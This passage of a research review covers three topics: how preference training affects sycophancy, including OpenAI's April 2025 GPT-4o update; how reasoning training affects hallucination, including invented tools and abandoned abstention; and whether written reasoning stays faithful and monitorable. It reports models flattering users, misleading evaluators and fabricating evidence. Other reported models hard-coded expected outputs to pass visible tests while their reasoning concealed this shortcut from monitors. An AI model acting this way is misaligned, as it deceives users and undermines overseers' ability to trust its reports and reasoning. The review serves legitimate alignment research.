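- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although it can name the right poet when asked.

Feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose as training went on, but the researchers reported no such rise in answer sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had probably contributed to its sycophancy too.

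When the researchers used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling, choosing among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3, stronger selection reduced both answer and mimicry sycophancy, although mimicry had risen under the other method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the starting models differed and keeping the best of 32 answers is only mild optimization.

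The score can also fall even when the reward favors honesty less than it could. The reward model consistently chose less sycophantic answers when the researchers began the dialogue it scored with a request for truthful answers.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested a reward model on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, a language model wrote a convincing reply that agreed with the misconception and a correction that explained the error. The reward model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred agreement 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more of the same ratings might not solve the problem.

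### Persuasion before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to read a story and decide which of two answers to a question was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

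| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the first setting, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its wrong answers had become more convincing.

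On the story questions, the models invented evidence both before and after training, but evaluators found the evidence invented after training more persuasive. On the programming task, the reward imitated how people often check code with a few simple tests. One faulty program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognize as faulty.

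*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) examined the code for the story experiments and found a serious flaw. The reward model never saw the story, so it could not check an answer against it. The policy saw only the beginning, which for about 86–88% of the questions didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. Training could therefore make the policy's answers more convincing, but could hardly make them more accurate. Jiaxin Wen, the original study's first author, told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier work had not read all of it either. However, those judges had other aids, and the published paper did not mention the restriction.

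Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with general chatbot preferences, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again hid the story from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

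These results undermine the claim that ordinary approval training produced the effect on the story questions. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we can't tell whether the corrected model would mislead people less when it is wrong. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues did not test what their models believed, so the experiment measures persuasion rather than lying.

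### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Wen and colleagues used substitutes for human approval during training, whereas OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users when it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, gave a fuller account. The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

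Before release, standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because the users' response was positive. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, so a model that pleases people too much should do well on both.

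The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and change how it used feedback to favor users' long-term satisfaction.

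This was a single deployment, and OpenAI's accounts include no sycophancy scores for the old model, the new one or any checkpoint between them, so we can't trace how sycophancy changed during training. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up data.

### When approval amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimizing a fixed reward makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. As with majority voting, the model that best trades off reward against a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Endorsement becomes more common if this multiplier is larger on average for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct the user. When the penalty is strong,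 this happens if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

With a weaker penalty, a few very highly rated answers can dominate the average, so the direction can change as optimization continues. Suppose a model corrects the user 80% of the time and earns a reward of 1 for doing so. It agrees bluntly 18% of the time, for a reward of 0, and agrees with great charm 2% of the time, for a reward of 3. The average reward for agreeing is only 0.3, yet stronger optimization eventually favors it:

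| Optimization strength (1/β) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that agree with the user | 20% | 17% | 21% | 58% | 91% |

Someone who stopped at 0.5 would conclude that training on approval reduces sycophancy. The numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues show that such reversals are possible in general. The calculation gives the ideal result for each value of β rather than successive steps of a run. Real training can reinforce the charming answer only if the model happens to write it.

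The theory also explains why some models might resist the effect. If a model almost always corrects the user, whatever the user believes, it produces few agreeing answers for training to amplify. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to human raters who favor answers that affirm the user's view, and propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. In their experiments, rewards that favored agreement were common and caused behavior to drift in every configuration they considered.

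*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two answers cannot fully separate the better one from the more agreeable one. This claim is probably too strong. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic choices from the same reward model just by adding a request for truthfulness, so the model must have learned part of that distinction.

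### From one training stage to the next

Developers of some open models publish a checkpoint from each stage of training. After pretraining on general text, the model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training with a method such as DPO. Some models finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on such checkpoints from three models. Each entry below gives the score after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

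| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 53.4 → 48.0 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 63.8 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Sharing the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 81.8 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 87.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 73.7 → 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest rise after supervised fine-tuning was 11.7 points, on opinions in OLMo 3. It came from the final stage, where the reward depended on checkable tasks rather than on anyone's approval.

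Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is in place before preference training, since the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. On the opinion test, this figure understates the effect of the later stages, because a model that ignored the user would still score about 50%. Above that baseline, the fine-tuned OLMo 3 showed about 68% as much agreement as the released model. Human approval may also have had an indirect influence before preference training, because much of the fine-tuning data came from other companies' models that had already gone through preference training.

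*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) provides something closer to continuous curves, from 741 checkpoints of 30 models. In one of its tests, a narrator puts peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend is deathly allergic to them. Huang and Cai insert a verdict of "wrong" as the model's own earlier answer, then have the user say that the action was acceptable. They measure how much more often the model drops its verdict after this disagreement than after a neutral remark. They also run each case with the opposite verdict, so the score measures yielding, whether or not the model was right to yield.

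OLMo 3 7B's score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 during pretraining, within 2,000 steps of the developers introducing instruction-style data. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first published checkpoint and showed no lasting trend over 53 checkpoints. Apertus 8B's score stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Across 29 models, the score changed by a median of 0.11 between the end of pretraining and release, rising in some models and falling in others. These results count against the simple account that models start out candid and learn to flatter from training on approval.

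### Why the direction differs

A model can change its answers less often because it has become more certain, even if users influence it as much as before. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated certainty from user influence by measuring how strongly a model preferred its own answer and how far a user's suggestion shifted that preference. For example, if a model favors its answer by 1 unit of log-odds, a suggestion that shifts the preference by 2 units will change the answer. If training raises the initial preference to 4 units, a suggestion that shifts it by 3 will not change the answer, even though the user now has more influence.

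Researchers found that pretrained models gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When a user merely objected after the model had answered, pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training gave way to objections more often than its pretrained version, even when both were equally certain. Preference training reduced this tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

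Results also depend on the choice of test. Huang and Cai found that post-training reduced yielding overall in the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO raised yielding in the same model from 12% to 32%, and that it stayed there through the final stage. The second study used factual questions that the model had first answered correctly, and started its comparison after supervised fine-tuning. Both results can be right, but neither is a general measure of whether the model became more sycophantic.

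The same study offers the clearest experimental evidence about the cause. In half of OLMo 3's preference data, the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model that was far less sycophantic. Training on only those pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from a wider mix of models, slightly reduced its sycophancy, but replacing the answers with pairs from the same large and small models more than doubled it.

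Hardly any of the OLMo 3 examples showed a user disputing a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Developers could therefore inspect the data without seeing the problem. The preferences in these results came from models or from a rule about model size, so the results are weaker evidence about training on human approval than about the method many developers now use instead.

A steady average can hide changes on individual questions. Huang and Cai found that a model's later training largely determines which questions it yields on most, and that these questions differ between models with the same pretraining. On one question about peanuts, the user's opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 in one model derived from Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.49 to 0.60 in another. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the checkpoint after preference training to identify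 the released model's most vulnerable questions gave 90% precision, compared with 50% using a related model.

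## Hallucination as reasoning training proceeds

Developers train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, using reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. The model usually earns an outcome reward, which depends only on whether a program accepts its final answer. Having no human rater to please removes one incentive for sycophancy, but a lucky guess earns as much as a worked-out answer, so this training may teach models to answer when they should admit that they don't know. In a few experiments, hallucination rose from checkpoint to checkpoint, but the best-known figures come from comparing finished models.

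### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a report on a model's safety testing, for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. It covers two tests of factual recall. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about 4,000 short questions on varied subjects. The table includes o1, an earlier reasoning model.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
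| PersonQA, accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 but also got more answers right. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. The numbers fit this explanation if both rates are shares of all the questions. In that case, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 left 8%, and the additional answers raised the share of right answers by 12 points and the share of wrong answers by 17.

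o1 was wrong on about 25% of the questions it attempted, and o3 on about 36%. The questions o1 skipped were probably harder, so o3's higher error rate doesn't necessarily mean it knew less. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world, but said more research was needed to explain the difference between o1 and o3.

The table compares three finished models, so it can't show how hallucination changed during any one model's training. PersonQA is also internal to OpenAI, and Willison (2025), writing a few days after the release, couldn't find further details about it.

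### Open models in pairs

Open models allow a closer comparison, because researchers can pair a reasoning model with an ordinary one from the same family. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tested six such pairs on three benchmarks, and the reasoning models hallucinated more on all three. On TruthfulQA and HalluQA, another model judged whether each answer was true. On HaluEval, the tested model only had to pick the correct one of two answers, so an error there was a misjudgment and not necessarily a fabrication.

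Only two of the six reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning themselves. The other four were distilled, meaning that developers fine-tuned smaller models on reasoning generated by R1. The result is therefore better evidence about reasoning models in general than about reinforcement learning.

Li and Ng also examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, got right and R1 got wrong. They traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. Since they chose only questions on which R1 did worse, the sample can't show whether reasoning does more harm than good overall.

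Li and Ng attribute the hallucinations to the outcome reward. Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability p of being correct, and only correct attempts earn reward. When p is 0.01, a basic training algorithm makes no update on 99 attempts in 100 and a large update on the other one. The variance of the update, relative to the square of its average, is (1 − p)/p, or 99 in this case. Li and Ng argue that the model must then keep its outputs varied enough to find correct answers, and that this variety produces more falsehoods. They add that a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns reward, so training cannot correct it.

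The last point explains how an error could persist, but not why training would create new ones. The argument about variety is also hard to reconcile with other findings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which reinforcement learning tended to make outputs less varied.

### Why guessing pays

A simpler calculation shows why an outcome reward encourages guessing. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer, loses λ for a wrong one, and gets 0 for "I don't know". If its chance of being right is p, then

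expected reward for answering = p − λ(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining whenever p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

| Chance of being right | No penalty for errors | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%. Developers could instead reward abstaining. If "I don't know" scores 0.4 and wrong answers score 0, the model does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 40%.

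The usual reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, also trains models not to abstain. Suppose a model training with GRPO tries a question eight times and gives one right answer, four wrong ones and three replies of "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so the right answer scores 0.875 above average and the other seven replies each score 0.125 below it. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer.

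If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on the model. Training on an unanswerable question therefore can't directly reinforce guessing. The model has to learn the habit on questions it sometimes gets right and carry it over to unanswerable ones.

Outcome rewards can reinforce invented evidence too. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a multimodal model on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a blank image. The model had to invent what the diagram would have shown, and it was rewarded when the invention happened to lead to the right answer. It still got better at ordinary problems with diagrams. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the rewarded solutions contained sound reasoning from the text, so training may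 have strengthened that reasoning along with the inventions.

### Losing the words "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reinforcement finetuning makes models guess more often on unanswerable questions. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on questions with no answer. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. All four gave that reply less often after training. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. The models had seldom abstained even before training, which limited how far their rates could fall.

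In one test problem, consecutive whole numbers are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. In the original problem the numbers start at 1, but the researchers removed this detail, so the problem no longer had a single answer. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and concluded that the erased one was 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions on which only "I don't know" earned reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after standard training. Abstention rates often leveled off within 50 steps in models that already had instruction training, but took 100 to 150 steps in Qwen2.5-7B, which had none. The smallest model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on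 ordinary problems usually fell by no more than five points, though it fell by as much as ten on one 40-question test.

This scheme rewards a model for spotting a defective problem, but answering "I don't know" to a sound problem that is too hard scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart and a share u of the problems are defective, abstaining scores u on average and answering scores (1 − u)p, where p is the model's chance of solving a sound problem. When a tenth of the problems are defective, abstaining scores higher only if p is below 1/9, but when half are defective, it scores higher whenever p is below 1. This may partly explain why Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 55% to 45% when half the training problems were unanswerable.

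After the mixed training, one model also abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. However, the experiment included no answerable general-knowledge questions, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like a competition problem would have scored just as well.

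### Inventing tools

Models that work as agents can also hallucinate about what they have done. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a test from 296 tools and wrote requests that a model can't fulfill without the right tool, such as one for the current time in Park Forest Village. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model should say that it can't complete the request, and the researchers counted it as a hallucination if the model made up a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

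One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to use tools and tested a checkpoint for hallucination every 100 steps. Hallucination rose in both versions of the test as the model got better at its training task. It also rose in a separate run on grade-school mathematics, which involved no tools. Each result tracks hallucination over the course of a single training run.

To find the cause, Yin and colleagues trained two versions of the same model on the tool-use task with identical data, reward and settings. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first.

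| | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase comes more from the reasoning step than from reinforcement learning in general. This is the best-controlled evidence on the question, but the model that reasoned first also learned much more, with its task reward rising by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other version. Its hallucination may have risen further simply because training changed it more. Comparing checkpoints with equal task reward would help separate the two explanations. The 100% figure is less informative than the 90.2%, because the irrelevant-tool prompt instructed reasoning models to think and then call functions.

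Switching reasoning on in a finished model had a smaller effect. Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning, hallucinated in 8.8% of the no-tool cases with reasoning and 5.1% without. If reasoning is the cause, most of its effect in the earlier experiment probably came from training with reasoning rather than from reasoning while answering.

The habit was hard to remove. Instructing the model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO training that favored honest admissions lowered it to 55.8%, still well above the starting model's rate, but also reduced the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34. The reward fell even though the researchers had tried to prevent needless refusals by also favoring tool use in the preference data when the right tool was available.

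### When hallucination falls

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) examined four reasoning models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. All four were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, which both test factual recall. Models trained with only one of the two stages hallucinated more. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning on its own is unstable.

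Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations. On SimpleQA, o3 was more accurate than o1 but also hallucinated more. Hu and colleagues regard the question as unsettled because Li and Ng found more hallucination even in models that had supervised training first. The two studies also used different tests, and a model could get better at recalling facts but worse at resisting misleading questions.

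Changing the reward can also reduce hallucination. Li and Ng scored each sentence of the model's reasoning against a reference text, giving it 1 if the text supported it, −1 if the text contradicted it, and 0 otherwise. They added the average of these scores to the outcome reward, and the trained models hallucinated less and improved at mathematics. The method needs a reliable reference text, so it would be hard to use on questions that nobody has answered yet.

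### Claude Fable 5 and other 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a net score, calculated as the number of right answers minus wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so this corresponds to a penalty of 1 per wrong answer in the calculation above. On PersonQA, the same formula would put o1 ahead of o3, by 31 points to 26.

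Anthropic ran four tests of factual recall without web search. Mythos 5 had a much higher net score than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on all four, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three of them. Opus 4.8 had improved on its predecessors mainly by abstaining when it was unsure, whereas Mythos 5 improved by getting more answers right.

Outside testing found a similar pattern. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked first on the AA-Omniscience benchmark for both factual recall and the overall index, which weighs recall against invented answers. But it ranked 15th on how well models avoid giving a wrong answer when they could decline.

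Anthropic also used two sets of 500 prompts. One set asked for a tool that the model didn't have, and the other referred to something missing, such as a file that wasn't attached. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model avoided making something up.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | 89% | 95% | 85% | 87% |
| Missing reference | 92% | 91% | 94% | 82% |

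Mythos 5 therefore invented something in 18% of the missing-reference cases, twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic connects this to the recall results, since a model that is more likely to answer gets more questions right but also makes up more when it lacks context. The missing-tool rates are far below the 90.2% that Yin and colleagues recorded, but the prompts differ, and Anthropic originally chose its prompts from cases in which an older model, Opus 4.6, had hallucinated.

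These scores compare finished models, and one of those models is already out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, measures hallucination on cases that users had flagged, so its results don't extend the PersonQA series from o1 and o3.

### Whether a hallucination is a lie

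A model that gives a wrong date it believes has made an honest mistake, but a guess presented as fact is harder to classify because it misrepresents how sure the model is. Few people would call a guess a lie on a mathematics test that accepts only a final answer, since the test leaves little room to express doubt. But guessing without saying so misleads someone who asks an ordinary question and expects the model to say when it is unsure.

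Anthropic treats wrong facts as a calibration problem and a model's false claims about its own situation as a self-awareness problem. Invented tool output seems closer to lying than a wrong date does, because the output describes something that never happened, but it is a lie only if the model represents that no tool ran. Yin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their mathematics-trained model, and the best one could tell correct responses from hallucinated ones about 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. This signal is weak, and a difference in activations does not necessarily mean that the model believes its response is false.

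Asking about the same thing in two ways gives better evidence. Anthropic asked models directly whether some nonexistent thing exists, then asked how people usually apply it, as if it existed. Anthropic counts a model as dishonest if it rejects the premise when asked directly but accepts it in the other question, because the direct answer shows it knows the premise is false. Opus 4.8 was the most consistent model, followed by Mythos 5. On the public part of the MASK benchmark, Mythos 5 lied less than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but more than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Repeating either test on successive checkpoints would show whether reasoning training makes a model less honest or only more likely to guess.

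## Whether written reasoning stays faithful under outcome rewards

Under an outcome reward, a model scores the same whether or not its written reasoning includes what led to its answer. Training could still make the reasoning more faithful if the model has to write out its work to get hard problems right. In several of the runs studied, faithfulness improved over the first few hundred training steps and then leveled off. In others it fell, and models seldom mentioned the shortcuts they had learned in training.

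Some of these studies measure monitorability, which is how well a reader of the written reasoning can predict or detect a given behavior. Monitorability depends on legibility as well as faithfulness, so it falls when solutions become unreadable, as in Kirchner and colleagues' training run that rewarded only correctness, or when a model's vocabulary shifts during training, as o3's did.

### Planting a hint

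Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning gives the hint as a reason.

The faithfulness rate is the share of kept cases that pass the last check. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then answers D after reading that a Stanford professor believes D is right. The case counts as faithful if the model's reasoning cites the professor's opinion, and unfaithful if it offers only a chemical argument for D.

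In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions with the professor hint, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 2,034 of 5,976 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as relying on the hint in 1,097 of these, a faithfulness rate of 53.9%. The rate was 35.5% when the hinted answer was presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key.

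An unsure model may change its answer for no particular reason, and about a third of such changes would land on the hinted option by chance. In those cases the hint had no influence, yet the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the hint. The test also covers only influences that researchers plant, so it would miss unwritten reasoning about how a grader will mark the answer.

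Results also depend on how researchers decide what counts as relying on a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, covering five kinds of hint.

| Classifier | All cases | Professor hint | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| Keyword rules, then a panel of three models | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
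| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

The keyword rules count any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. For this hint, the combined method accepted 883 cases that Sonnet rejected, and rejected only 2 that Sonnet accepted. The choice of classifier can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B was first by the combined method and seventh by Sonnet. Using one classifier throughout a training run avoids much of this problem. But if a model learned to mention the hint without saying that it relied on the hint, its score under the keyword rules would still improve.

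### Early gains that level off

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with the six kinds of hint that Young later adapted. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1's did so 39%. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised faithfulness at first, but the gains were modest and leveled off well short of full disclosure.

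When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. This shows that a model can learn a new exploit without learning to write about it. Young goes further and takes it as a sign that outcome-based training actively separates a model's behavior from its stated reasoning, but a disclosure rate that stays low doesn't show that training lowered it.

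OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that also takes account of false alarms. In a hint test, a monitor reads the reasoning and flags the cases in which it thinks the hint changed the answer. The score is

share of influenced cases flagged × share of uninfluenced cases cleared.

A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced cases and clears 75% of the others scores 0.60. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.

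Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, cite both the Anthropic and the OpenAI study as evidence that monitorability improves early, then levels off or declines with further training. They don't say which study found a plateau and which found a decline, and a plateau would be much less worrying. In their own experiments, they trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for 800 steps of GRPO on different kinds of problems. The table shows the changes in monitorability score, averaged across the two models.

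| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The table probably exaggerates how much of the gain comes early. The first column compares the best early checkpoint with a single starting score, so random variation alone would tend to produce a positive number. On average, though, the models trained on mathematics never exceeded their early peak in the next 500 steps.

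The training data mattered at least as much as the length of the run. Training on science made Qwen3-4B considerably harder to monitor on programming questions and on a test of deliberate underperformance. Training on instruction following, which rewards a model for satisfying stated constraints, helped even when it came late. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.639 after 600 steps on the other three kinds of problem and then 600 on instruction following, compared with 0.542 in 800 steps without instruction following. The smaller model peaked at 0.566 with instruction following and 0.420 without it. The runs with instruction following were also longer, but late gains in the other runs were small, so the extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

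Harder training problems produced less monitorable models. After 400 steps of training on mathematics, the smaller model's average score was 0.39 with easy training problems and 0.21 with hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that because a model rarely solves the hard problems, training has few successes to reinforce and doesn't lead the model to reason consistently.

This fits their broader explanation that monitorability improves because training makes the model's outputs less varied. Checkpoints with less varied outputs usually scored higher on monitorability. On one set of medical questions, the correlation between monitorability and entropy, a measure of variety, was about −0.82. But outputs tend to become less varied as training goes on, so any score that also rises with training would show a similar correlation.

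Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability rose as the model attended more to the prompt, and was lower when the model attended more to its reasoning while producing the answer. They conclude that the gains in monitorability don't come from stronger reliance on the reasoning, and warn that a high monitorability score could be falsely reassuring. If the reasoning and the answer both follow the prompt closely, the reasoning may mention a hint without having led to the answer.

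However, attention weights are weak evidence about what causes an answer, and another of their tests had a contrary result. They replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability tended to follow the altered reasoning more often. The relationship was less consistent in the smaller model.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

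When hints stay in the prompt throughout training, a model can learn to use them as a shortcut. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so a model could get about 75% of the answers right by always copying it, without doing any arithmetic. Under ordinary outcome rewards, the model's accuracy leveled off near that figure. It followed wrong guesses increasingly often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them.

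The same thing happened when a larger Gemma 3 model learned to repair faulty programs and earned reward for passing tests it could see. Its pass rate approached 100% on those tests but leveled off at about 32% on hidden tests. The model increasingly wrote programs that simply looked up the expected outputs, and its reasoning almost never revealed this.

The third experiment gives the clearest evidence of a decline, because the training data contained no hints, so training never rewarded the model for using or hiding them. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems and tested checkpoints on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. As training went on, the reasoning became less likely to mention the hints that the model followed.

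The problems on which the model follows a hint can change during training. If the model learns to resist obvious hints but still follows subtle ones, disclosure could drop even though the model's tendency to disclose on any given problem stays the same. The overall rate of following hints would then probably fall too, unless the model began to follow hints on other problems.

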